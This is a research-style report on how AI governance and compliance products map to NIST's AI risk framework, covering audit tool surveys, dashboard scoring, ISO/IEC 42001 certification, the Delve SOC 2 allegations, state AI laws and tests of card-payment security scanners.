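| Information security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Obscene, degrading and/or abusive content | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value chain and component integration | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

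Only data privacy and information security meet all four conditions, which fits the market so far. Google's mapping of the profile covers little besides data privacy, and Gartner expects far more spending on AI security products than on governance platforms. But this is weak evidence for the explanation, because anyone who already knows what vendors sell can choose conditions to match. Strong sales of products for risks that fail several conditions would be evidence against the explanation.

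The ratings also depend on the buyer. A failure of information integrity, such as publishing a fabricated story, would directly harm a newspaper, so a newspaper has more reason than a manufacturer to pay for tools that check where an image came from. A company that trains its own models can measure its electricity use and inspect its training data, but a company that rents a model usually cannot.

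Even when a risk has a "yes" in every column, products address only part of it. Most security products protect the buyer's own systems, so they would do little for a stranger who is hacked with the help of an AI model.

### What researchers found when they counted tools

No published study appears to count products for each of the twelve risks, but researchers have sorted tools by purpose and by user. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 AI audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023. They also interviewed 35 people at technology companies, government agencies, universities and non-profits who carry out audits or build audit tools.

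Most of the tools helped auditors set standards or evaluate systems. Ojewale and colleagues counted 184 tools for standards and 116 for analysing performance, including accuracy, fairness and explainability. Only 43 helped auditors discover harms, 13 supported advocacy by affected people, and 2 helped communicate an audit's results. (The paper's summary table gives slightly different counts.) Auditors told the researchers that finding the full range of harms required talking to the people an AI system affects, but they said they didn't always have the tools to do this.

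Many of the tools for standards are not software. Seventy-five are statements of principles, and only 8 per cent of the standards tools come with code or data, so there can be many tools but very little automation.

Commercial incentives cannot fully explain the shortage of tools for discovering harms, because 77.9 per cent of the tools in the collection were free and open-source. But for-profit developers and other organisations tended to build different kinds of tools. For-profit developers built 75 per cent of the tools that give auditors controlled access to a company's data or models, but only 19 per cent of the tools for collecting evidence independently. Under controlled access, the company being audited decides what the auditor sees. One auditor complained that the people given access are usually those "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

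Interviewees also complained that templates and checklists focused too much on fairness, and they wanted help with privacy, transparency and explainability as well. The shortages of 2022 and 2023 therefore differ in part from those in today's commercial market, where privacy is among the best-served risks. Researchers had produced many free tools for measuring bias, and vendors later found more buyers for tools that protect data.

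A newer review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), found a similar shortage of tools for affected people. It sorted 226 tools from the research literature by the groups of people they address and the stage of an AI system's life they cover. The groups come from NIST's framework. The percentages below are shares of the tools whose creators reported some kind of validation, and a tool can count in several rows.

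| People or stage addressed | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|
| Developers | 78.0% |
| Designers | 53.7% |
| Organisational leaders | 18.3% |
| End users | 11.0% |
| Affected communities | 9.8% |
| Building the statistical model | 59.8% |
| Monitoring after release | 26.8% |
| Deciding whether AI is worth using at all | 17.1% |

The last row matters for outcomes such as Manage 1.1, in which NIST asks whether a system should go ahead. Only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, involved affected communities at this stage. It brings people together to discuss a proposed technology. Most of the few tools for these communities are for monitoring a system, which may already have harmed them by then.

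This review describes research more than the market. Kuehnert and colleagues searched academic databases and left out tools available only on request, which would exclude many commercial products. Vendors also seem to have different priorities from researchers. Monitoring is rare among the reviewed tools but standard in commercial security and governance software.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that existing guidance and tools mainly help organisations govern their own AI. An outsider who wants to check whether a company's system is safe has fewer options.

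Tools can also influence which work people think they need to do. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates. Many of the toolkits called for involving a wide range of people, but most of their help was for individual technical staff. They gave little guidance on what an engineer should do if a manager wants to release a system despite a problem. The study analysed the toolkits, not how people used them, so it cannot show whether engineers who used them paid less attention to such conflicts.

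### Whether the tools work

A risk can have many products and still go largely unmanaged if the products don't work. Kuehnert and colleagues found that only 36.3 per cent of the tools they reviewed came with any evidence of validation, even counting hypothetical case studies. They warn that unvalidated tools could give organisations false assurance.

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications evaluating 27 tools, 15 of which came from industry. Most of the publications examined whether people could use the tool easily. Only four directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool causes the intended change, such as less misuse of data. At least three of those four were about workshop guides rather than software.

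Ease of use can conflict with effectiveness. Some tools are supposed to make developers stop and reconsider their work, but busy developers prefer tools that fit their existing routine. One publication in the study compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation could save time but reduce users' understanding. Evaluators also usually tested people working alone. A developer might find a bias test simple in the laboratory and then fail to persuade a manager to act on the result.

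Some of the measurements for bias were poor. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed 18 AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, 38 per cent of the tools included "faulty fixes", mainly for fairness and explainability. Some lacked ordinary quality checks, and others used a measure in a setting it did not suit. Governments and international bodies used these tools, so the problem extended beyond companies buying software. In later comments to NIST, the World Privacy Forum warned that ineffective tools could create "a false sense of confidence".

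These studies are fairly old for AI, and today's tools may be better. But the studies still suggest caution about the "yes" ratings for screens in the table of twelve risks, because a tool can easily display a fairness score that doesn't measure what matters to the people a system judges.

### What commercial platforms automate

More recently, Yang and colleagues compared ten prominent commercial platforms to design PASTA, their own tool for checking AI systems against laws. They counted a platform as having a function only if the vendor explicitly supports it.

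| Function | Platforms that offer it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Register of AI systems | 10 |
| Risk assessment | 9 |
| Automated testing or guardrails | 8 |
| Assessment against laws or frameworks | 7 |

Besides security, the automated tests can cover fairness, accuracy, robustness and AI systems that employees use without permission, depending on the platform. This is evidence against a simple version of the narrowing claim, that vendors sell only protection against leaks and attacks.

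Assessment against laws and frameworks is often much less automated. Credo AI, LumeNova, VerifyWise and Collibra use questionnaires. A customer registers an AI system and then answers questions about a particular law or framework, such as NIST's. The software selects the questions and stores the answers, but someone at the customer's company has to find the information needed to answer.

OneTrust, OpenLayer and Vanta instead connect to the customer's systems and check them automatically. This saves work and makes it harder for a customer to give an inaccurate answer. But Yang and colleagues point out that the checks need source code or technical data, so they can only begin once the system exists. By then, the company has spent money building it and has more reason to release it.

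Newer AI tools could help earlier, because they can read ordinary documents. PASTA uses a language model to compare a written description of a system with five enacted or proposed laws, which takes under two minutes and costs about $3. Its scores for how badly a system violated a law had a correlation of 0.63 with human experts' scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A small company could run this check before writing any code, although a description will not reveal a harm nobody at the company has thought of.

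Price may limit who can use the commercial platforms. Yang and colleagues list VerifyWise at $799 a month for five AI uses and two frameworks, and Collibra at $170,000 a year. Several other vendors don't publish their prices.

Larger security companies have also been buying AI security start-ups. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks announced that it would buy Protect AI, which scans AI models for security flaws, and SentinelOne announced that it would buy Prompt Security, which monitors employees' use of AI. Check Point and F5 announced deals to buy Lakera and CalypsoAI, which both protect AI applications from attacks such as prompt injection. Customers of these larger companies may now get AI security without looking for a new supplier.

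The deals are weak evidence of narrowing, because security companies would buy mostly security start-ups anyway. Companies also bought makers of other kinds of AI tools. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, bought Weights & Biases, whose software helps developers track how well their models perform.

### What is in the vendors' own catalogues

The catalogues vendors publish are the best evidence that they take a broad view of risk. The Unified Control Framework, by Eisenberg and colleagues at Credo AI, lists 50 ways AI could cause harm and 42 controls to reduce them. Only seven of the 50 concern security or privacy. Five concern wider effects on society, such as inequality and the concentration of power, and another is environmental harm. The list even includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, which is not among NIST's twelve risks.

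IBM's catalogue is similarly broad. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) defines 67 risks, 18 of which IBM classes as non-technical. The non-technical risks include job losses, environmental damage, poor conditions for the workers who prepare training data, and failure to consult affected communities. IBM has since added a category for AI agents, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026). Bagehorn and colleagues report that companies use the Atlas to start discussions about which risks apply to them. A company that had considered only leaks could learn about many other risks this way, contrary to the narrowing claim.

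Companies other than Credo AI and IBM also discuss risks that no product could fix, though acknowledging a risk is much easier than reducing it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, warning that some vendors may "cut corners" to keep up with their rivals.

Eisenberg and colleagues at Credo AI found that earlier industry frameworks were narrower than academic ones. The industry frameworks covered security, privacy, explainability and performance but gave little attention to risks to society. The academic ones often left out business problems such as dependence on suppliers. The researchers combined the two and added a type of risk they found in neither, "operational" risk, which covers problems with integrating, maintaining and scaling AI systems. These problems fall mainly on the buyer,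 so the addition makes commercial sense, but it also fills a real gap.

Only four of Credo AI's 42 control descriptions explicitly call for automation by the company using the controls. These four cover security scanning, alerts about unfair performance, content moderation, and notices that tell people they are dealing with AI. Software clearly has a large role in several others, including access control and the detection of privacy leaks. The table below gives examples with varying degrees of software involvement. The division of work between software and people is inferred from the descriptions.

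| Control | What software can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Enforce permissions and log each use | Decide who needs access |
| Privacy incidents | Detect personal data in outputs | Investigate and deal with the consequences |
| Fairness after release | Alert staff when results differ between groups | Decide which differences are acceptable and fix the cause |
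| Environmental impact | Track energy use and emissions | Decide whether to use smaller models or less AI |
| Societal impact | Store the assessment | Consult affected people and judge effects on jobs and power |
| Responsible development policy | Store the policy and record approvals | Resist competitive pressure to release a system too early |

For access control, Credo AI's sample guidance names software such as Okta and Splunk, and most of the evidence it suggests is machine-generated, such as configuration files and logs. For societal impact, the main evidence would presumably be a document the company wrote about itself. Both controls can appear as complete in the same software.

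Eisenberg and colleagues say that staff commonly read a requirement in the governance software, make sure that someone does the work elsewhere, and then report back with evidence. They call this process laborious and want to automate more of it. But automation is easier for access logs than for consultation, so the risks that already have the most software may benefit first.

IBM offers detectors and recommended actions for the risks in its Atlas. Detectors run alongside an AI system and look for problems such as social bias or prompt injection. Recommended actions are procedures for people to follow, which IBM took from NIST's framework. For a risk without a detector, a customer may therefore get NIST's suggestions in a more convenient form. Bagehorn and colleagues don't say how many of the 67 risks have detectors. A detector would be hard to build for job losses or the treatment of data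 workers, because a model's outputs contain little evidence of either.

Language models can now help fill in the forms as well. IBM's open-source tools use them to suggest which risks apply to a proposed use and to draft answers to compliance questionnaires. *GAF-Guard* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that uses these tools to complete questionnaires automatically. This could help a small company that would otherwise skip the questionnaire, and the draft may mention a risk its staff had missed. But a company could also complete its questionnaire on affected communities without speaking to anyone in them. Bagehorn and colleagues say that human oversight and manual checks remain essential for compliance.

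Neither catalogue measures how much its controls or actions reduce risk. Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each control has more than a negligible effect on the risks matched to it, and they call the lack of measurement a critical limitation. They checked their framework mainly through interviews with colleagues. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which proposes a complementary system, praises Credo AI's catalogue but points out that a control can match the right regulation without being enforced.

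Eisenberg and colleagues added a forty-second control to their catalogue after comparing it with Colorado's AI law. As passed in 2024, the law required companies to disclose discrimination that they discovered in high-risk AI systems. The catalogue had procedures for incidents involving harmful content and privacy, but no general procedure that covered discrimination. Unfair treatment of different groups was already among their 50 risks, but they noticed the missing control only when they made the comparison.

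## How product evidence comes to be accepted as proof of compliance

A product mapping has little effect until a regulator, customer, insurer or auditor accepts it as proof that a company manages its AI risks.

### What the law accepts

Colorado's original AI law gave companies a legal reason to follow a voluntary framework. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) included an affirmative defence, which can defeat a case even if the violation happened. To use it, a company had to discover and fix the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" a risk management framework, and to prove all this to the state's attorney general.

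The law named the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, so a company relying on that option had to follow both. It could instead follow another recognised framework at least as strict as the law itself, or one the attorney general had designated. A company could use the defence only against the attorney general, so it would not have helped if a rejected job applicant sued under a different law.

It is unclear how a company would have proved compliance with the NIST framework, which NIST says is not a checklist. A vendor's table with 47 of 72 rows filled would have been an obvious thing to submit. The Colorado law never took effect, so nobody found out whether the attorney general would have accepted one. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

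The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them. The law no longer requires impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). GLACIS (2026), a vendor, lists the legal defence for following NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 among the provisions removed. A company that had bought a product mapping to use this defence therefore got no legal benefit from it in Colorado.

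Texas has a similar defence in force. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a defendant "may not be found liable" if, for example, it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework.

| | Colorado's 2024 law | Texas law |
|---|---|---|
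| What the company must do about the violation | Discover and cure it | Discover it |
| When the company needs a framework | Always | Only if it found the violation through internal review |
| Framework named | NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST Generative AI Profile |
| How closely the company must follow it | "in compliance with" | "substantially complies" |
| Status | Repealed before it took effect | In force since 1 January 2026 |

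The Texas law doesn't specify how many of the profile's suggested actions amount to substantial compliance. Google Cloud's mapping has settings for only two of them. A court probably wouldn't accept that as substantial compliance, but it might find a fuller table persuasive, especially if nobody compared the rows with NIST's text.

The defence may rarely matter in practice. Most of the Texas prohibitions apply only to people who intend a specific harm, such as unlawful discrimination, so an employer whose system rejects good applicants by mistake may not need a defence. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

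### What customers ask for

Customers can demand proof of compliance even when no law requires it. Before a large company buys software, its security or procurement staff often send the seller a questionnaire and ask for supporting documents. In the United States, the usual document is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the seller's controls over security and related matters. The report is voluntary, but many sellers cannot win large contracts without one.

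Vendors of compliance automation advertise to sellers in this position. Constantin (2026) reports in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing* that the vendor Scytale put up billboards and hired an LED truck during a New York technology week. Its message was that a potential customer had just asked for SOC 2 and the seller didn't have it. The campaign shows what Scytale thinks start-ups worry about, but it doesn't measure how many deals they lose.

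Buyers have also begun to ask about AI. Dhiman reports that American agencies and procurement teams increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline. In 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a catalogue of 243 AI controls with a questionnaire for suppliers and mappings to the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. If a supplier's governance software contains these mappings, the supplier can answer much of such a questionnaire from its existing records.

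What buyers accept as proof varies. DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous customer of the compliance automation company Delve, wrote in *Delve* that quite a few large buyers never looked at the customer's SOC 2 report and just ticked an internal box. Others sent questionnaires. Delve's software answered about 70 per cent of the questions, using template policies that the customer had adopted but not put into practice. Some of the answers described security tests that had never happened, and the customer did not tell the buyers.

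Stricter buyers then asked for the test report and the latest risk assessment. The customer could not produce honest versions in time and lost several deals. This is one company's account, and Delve denies the wider accusations of the person who gave it. But it suggests asking for the underlying document can be an effective check. For AI, a buyer could ask for the minutes of a decision to delay or cancel a system instead of asking whether the supplier has an approval process.

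Most buyers don't have time to do this for every supplier. Joseph Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, argues that buyers shouldn't treat a SOC 2 report as a tick-box exercise when managing suppliers (Lazzarotti, in *The Delve Scandal*), but a procurement officer with a hundred suppliers and a deadline may still do so.

### What insurers ask for

Some insurers have responded to AI by declining to cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect directors. Under a broad exclusion, a company could prove that it met all 72 NIST outcomes and still have no cover for harm from its chatbot.

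Evidence is worth more when the insurer offers cover but first asks how the company manages AI. A good answer might lead to a lower premium or a higher limit. Insurers also have a reason to care whether the answer is true, because they pay if things go wrong. But they care mainly about losses they would have to pay for. Someone who never learns that the company's AI rejected them unfairly won't make a claim, so the insurer may have little interest in preventing such decisions.

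Insurers sometimes check an applicant's answers only after a loss. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a cyber insurance policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it only to protect its firewall. The two companies agreed to void the policy. A firm that copies an inaccurate answer from its compliance software into an insurance application could lose its cover in the same way.

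The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are piloting an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it should launch fully in early 2027. If insurers required this certification for coverage, its tests could influence companies more than the NIST framework does.

### How a dashboard produces a score

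Compliance dashboards save companies from gathering some of the evidence by hand. Microsoft Purview Compliance Manager has templates for the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, according to Microsoft. A customer chooses a template, and the software turns it into a list of improvement actions. The software can test some of these actions automatically by reading the customer's settings. For the others, staff do the work, upload a document and record the result.

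Each action is worth points, and the score is the share of available points the customer has earned. Microsoft's published method classifies actions as preventive (stopping a problem), detective (finding one), or corrective (limiting the damage). It also separates mandatory actions, which users cannot bypass, from discretionary ones, which rely on users to follow a policy.

| Type of action | Mandatory | Discretionary |
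|---|---|---|
| Preventive | 27 points | 9 points |
| Detective | 3 points | 1 point |
| Corrective | 3 points | 1 point |

Suppose an assessment consists of eight preventive, four detective and four corrective actions, all mandatory. The total is 8 × 27 + 4 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 240 points. A company that completes only the preventive actions earns 216 points, or 90 per cent, although it has done only half the actions and has no way to detect or respond to a failure.

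These weights make sense for protecting data, because a company usually can't retrieve information after it leaks. They suit AI less well because many AI problems appear only after release, so monitoring a system and being ready to switch it off may matter more than any setting. The method also gives more credit for controls that work without anyone's cooperation, but an outcome such as a safety-first culture depends entirely on cooperation.

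The overall score also includes points for actions that Microsoft carries out on its own services. A new customer can therefore have a respectable score before doing anything, whereas EPC Group does not count a match until someone has tested it. Microsoft cautions that the score is not an absolute measure of compliance, but a director who sees 80 per cent on a slide may not know that.

*Audit smarter* (Khurana and Bhangale, 2025) introduced Google Cloud's Recommended AI Controls, which use the NIST framework as one of their baselines. The customer selects the framework in Google's Audit Manager, chooses which cloud projects to include, and starts the audit. Audit Manager collects evidence from Google's services and produces a report that gives each control a status and a link to the evidence. The customer can share the report with external auditors in one click.

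Khurana and Bhangale begin by asking how a company can prove that its AI systems follow internal policies and changing regulations, but their seven example controls are much narrower than that question. They include removing excessive permissions, encrypting data with the customer's own keys, scanning software for vulnerabilities and logging who did what. A company could pass all seven while using a hiring model that discriminates against women. Google describes the result as the security and compliance posture of AI workloads on its cloud, which is reasonable as long as readers understand that it covers nothing else.

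A setting that software reads directly from a server is harder to fake than a screenshot, and a daily test can catch a change that an annual audit would miss. But this kind of automatic evidence exists for only some of a framework's outcomes. An auditor who receives a thick file of access control logs and a two-page memo on affected communities may spend longer on the logs.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

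An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate involves more outside scrutiny than a dashboard score, but the company still makes several choices before the auditor arrives. It first decides which parts of the organisation and which AI activities its management system will cover. It then assesses the risks within that scope and decides which controls it needs.

The company records these decisions in a statement of applicability. It compares its chosen controls with the 38 in the standard's annex, lists the ones it considers necessary, and justifies what it includes and leaves out. For example, a company that only buys finished AI systems might exclude some controls on how developers prepare training data. A company can also add its own controls.

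Auditors usually work in two stages, first checking the documents and the company's readiness, then checking whether the system works in practice. They interview staff, examine samples of records and report failures that the company has to correct before it can get the certificate. Product evidence is useful here because an access log, unlike a written policy, can show that a control operated all year.

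Private certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check the certifiers' competence and independence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifiers. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added rules for certifying AI management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. These should make it harder for a firm with experience only in information security to sell quick AI audits. But a certifier can still operate without accreditation, so a buyer needs to check who, if anyone, accredited it.

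A narrow view of risk can enter this process in three places:

- **The scope.** When Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, the certificate covered four services, among them Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. Amazon's other AI services were outside it. The announcement named the four, but a salesperson could truthfully tell a customer that the company is certified and leave out the rest.
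- **The risk assessment.** If a company's software suggests ten standard risks and the company accepts them, the controls will follow from those ten. The statement of applicability may then justify every exclusion perfectly well, because nobody listed the risk that would have required the missing control.
- **The impact assessment.** Because the standard sets no limit on acceptable harm, a company can identify a serious effect on individuals or society, document it and decide to proceed.

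The auditor can challenge all of these. Certifiers must describe the scope on the certificate without misleading readers, and they return every year for a surveillance audit. A good auditor would question a recruitment firm that left its hiring model out of scope, or an assessment that covered only leaks and hacking. But the company chooses and pays the certifier, and one that asks difficult questions may lose the business to a less strict competitor. Customers could add pressure by asking for the scope and the statement of applicability along with the certificate.

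### The Delve case

Delve promised to use AI to get customers through SOC 2 and other audits quickly. The company was founded in 2023 and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The 2026 allegations against it concerned auditors' dependence on the software that prepares the evidence they are supposed to check.

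In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to confidential audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver and colleagues at other Delve customers analysed the files and published their accusations in March 2026. They alleged that Delve supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the conclusions that independent auditors were supposed to reach.

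The files included 494 draft SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found the same oddly worded sentence about security software in 493 of them. Of these drafts, 259 were Type II reports, in which auditors test whether controls worked over a period of months. All 259 included the conclusion that a control could not be tested because "there no security incidents", with the same missing word.

Another row in these reports was filled in, but its conclusion did not fit the control. The control was that the company had cyber insurance. In all 259 drafts, the conclusion was that the auditor could not test it because there had been no cyber incidents. An auditor can check for insurance by reading the policy, whether or not there has been an incident.

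Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the main accusations. Delve says that it never issues compliance reports and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and write the final opinions. It also says that the overlap between reports is normal because customers use a standard set of controls, and that the minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit.

Both sides agree that Delve provided draft reports, so the dispute is largely about what the auditors did next. Standard wording is unsurprising in a list of controls but harder to explain in test results, which should depend on each company. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its own systems. But drafts alone can't prove that auditors signed them unchanged. Proving that would require comparing the final reports with the auditors' working papers.

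DeepDelver alleged that more than 99 per cent of Delve's recent customers used two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. Delve says customers could choose their own auditor.

Delve later apologised to customers for falling short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik announced that the company had removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits and stopped all automation that interacts with audits. He also called the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory. Customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow said they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

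The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has treated the problem as wider than one vendor. In *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), AICPA vice president Carl Mayes warned that some firms rely too heavily on outside SOC platforms without using professional judgement. Audit firms in the AICPA's programme undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. The AICPA now tells reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. It advises those who see warning signs, such as an unreasonably fast audit, to compare several reports, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

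This change is sensible because copying is almost invisible in a single report. Each Delve customer saw only one report, which may have looked thorough. The copying became obvious when someone had 494 reports to compare.

Peer review can still be slow. Firms normally undergo it every three years, and a new audit firm can sell reports before its first review (Lema, *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*). In April 2026, the AICPA proposed sending complaints about audit work to the firm's current or next peer review instead of to the AICPA's ethics division. The AICPA's *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) cites faster and more effective remedies as reasons. However, a complaint made just after a review might have to wait for the next one.

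On AWS Marketplace, Delve also listed ISO 42001 and the NIST AI framework among the standards it supports, and offered "a trusted compliance report" to help close deals. Amazon doesn't vouch for the accuracy of sellers' descriptions. The listing shows that a company can sell the same kind of service for AI as for security, to the same customers and for the same reason. It isn't evidence that Delve mishandled any AI audits, and DeepDelver's analysis concerned SOC 2.

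The Delve case is poor evidence for the narrowing claim, which concerns genuine evidence that covers too few risks. If the allegations are true, Delve faked evidence for controls that were already in the framework. A vendor could cause narrowing while keeping accurate logs, or fake evidence for every risk on NIST's list without narrowing it. The case also doesn't show how common such conduct is among Delve's competitors. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises customers of any platform to pick five to ten controls at random and check that the evidence exists. That would catch fabrication, but it wouldn't reveal risks missing from the list.

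### Why courts might defer to compliance forms

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how routines that companies invent can come to define what a law requires, focusing on American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left employers unsure how to show that they had complied. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and training. As these spread, they came to seem normal for a responsible employer, and judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment.

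*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested this on 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. It distinguished opinions that merely mentioned an employer's procedures from those in which the judge deferred to them, inferring fair treatment without examining whether the procedures worked. Deference increased over time and was most likely when the people suing had few resources and when the case depended on things a judge could not observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

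AI governance seems a good candidate for the same process because the frameworks are vague, the inner workings of AI systems are hard to examine, and a rejected applicant usually has much less money than the employer. Judges took decades to give weight to employers' procedures, but Colorado's first law would have provided a defence for following frameworks from the start, before anyone knew whether following them reduced discrimination.

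Deferring to procedures is a mistake only if they don't work, and some do. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Making specific people responsible for diversity had the broadest effect, while diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. This favours outcomes such as NIST's Govern 2.3, on executive responsibility, over completed training modules. It is only an analogy, though, and courts have had little chance to decide how much weight to give AI frameworks.

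### Whose view of risk is in the software

Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor, argues in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010) that compliance software can change a company's decisions even if no court or customer ever sees its output. He points out that programmers have to turn uncertain legal requirements into rules a computer can follow. In doing so, they decide which risks to include, how to measure them and what counts as normal. Managers then see a precise number or a green light, with little sign of these judgements. They may trust the result too much, and outsiders find it hard to examine.

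Bamberger's main evidence is the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on risk models that made dangerous investments look safe. The crisis shows how much harm misplaced confidence in software can do, but it had many causes, and he did not compare similar banks with and without the software. Bank models also predicted financial losses, whereas much AI governance software only records whether someone has completed a task.

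Current products offer some support for his argument. Microsoft's guide to governing AI for regulatory compliance starts with logging and keeping AI interactions, detecting uses that may break the rules, and searching records for investigations. It makes sense for a company that already sells document management software to emphasise these tasks. The guide's nine steps also include privacy assessments, filters for harmful or incorrect content, and tools for approving or blocking AI apps, but none mentions consulting the people an AI system affects.

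However, software makers' views of risk differ, and the catalogues from Credo AI and IBM are broad. If Bamberger is right, software built on these catalogues could widen a customer's view of risk. Ari Waldman has since studied a similar influence among privacy vendors. Researchers could test this for AI by giving comparable companies different vendors' default risk lists and tracking which risks the companies later discussed, funded and acted on.

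## Cybersecurity: card-payment scans, the NIST framework and attack catalogues

Cybersecurity had standards, and products mapped to them, before AI did, and researchers have tested what some of those products find. Three cases bear on the narrowing claim: a payment card standard that shops must follow under their contracts with banks, a voluntary NIST framework, and a catalogue of attack techniques that vendors use to advertise coverage.

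### Card-payment scans

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers every organisation that handles card data. No US federal law requires it, although some state laws refer to it. Contracts enforce it, and a shop has to report its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments or risk losing its account.

Every quarter, a scanning company probes an online shop's website from outside for security flaws. The shop also fills in a questionnaire about itself, and only large merchants need a visit from an auditor as well. For most online shops, compliance therefore rests on the scan and their own answers. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card brands founded, tests and approves the scanning companies.

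A scan can confirm little of what the questionnaire covers. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, found that 271 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version concerned company policies and the capabilities of the shop's software, which no outsider can check automatically. A scanner could check 31 of the other 69, or 9 per cent of the whole questionnaire.

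To test the scanners, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle find from outside. They ordered scans from six companies. After each scan they fixed only what the company required and ordered another, until the shop passed.

| Scanner | Approved by the Council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
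|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

Scanners 1 and 4 have the same results because scanner 4 runs on scanner 1's technology. Scanner 4 costs a sixth as much. Five of the six scanners certified a shop that had at least 15 flaws.

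Some of these failures were technical. None of the six detected that the shop accepted login details over an unencrypted connection, and none found the two login forms through which an attacker could send commands to the database. Flaws like these are hard to find from outside, and four general website scanners did little better. But some of the six also let through flaws that they had found. All six reported that the shop's database was open to the internet, which is an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, yet four of them certified the shop.

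Scanning companies, like ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, can lose business by being strict. Jeremiah Grossman, technology chief of the approved scanning company WhiteHat Security, said in eWEEK's *Security Experts* in 2007 that some customers wanted to argue about how serious a flaw was because they needed to pass, and that WhiteHat sent them to another vendor it expected to be easier. Grossman was talking about his competitors, so he was not neutral, but the 2019 results fit his account.

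A strict scanner can also create unnecessary work. Scanner 2, the best of the six, reported a flaw that did not exist, and Rahaman and colleagues had to change the shop's code to get their certificate.

They then checked 1,203 real shopping sites for 17 of the flaws, using tests that would not disturb the sites. They found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified the shop from certification. They assumed that most of these shops had passed a scan, but could not confirm it. Some banks may not have read the reports.

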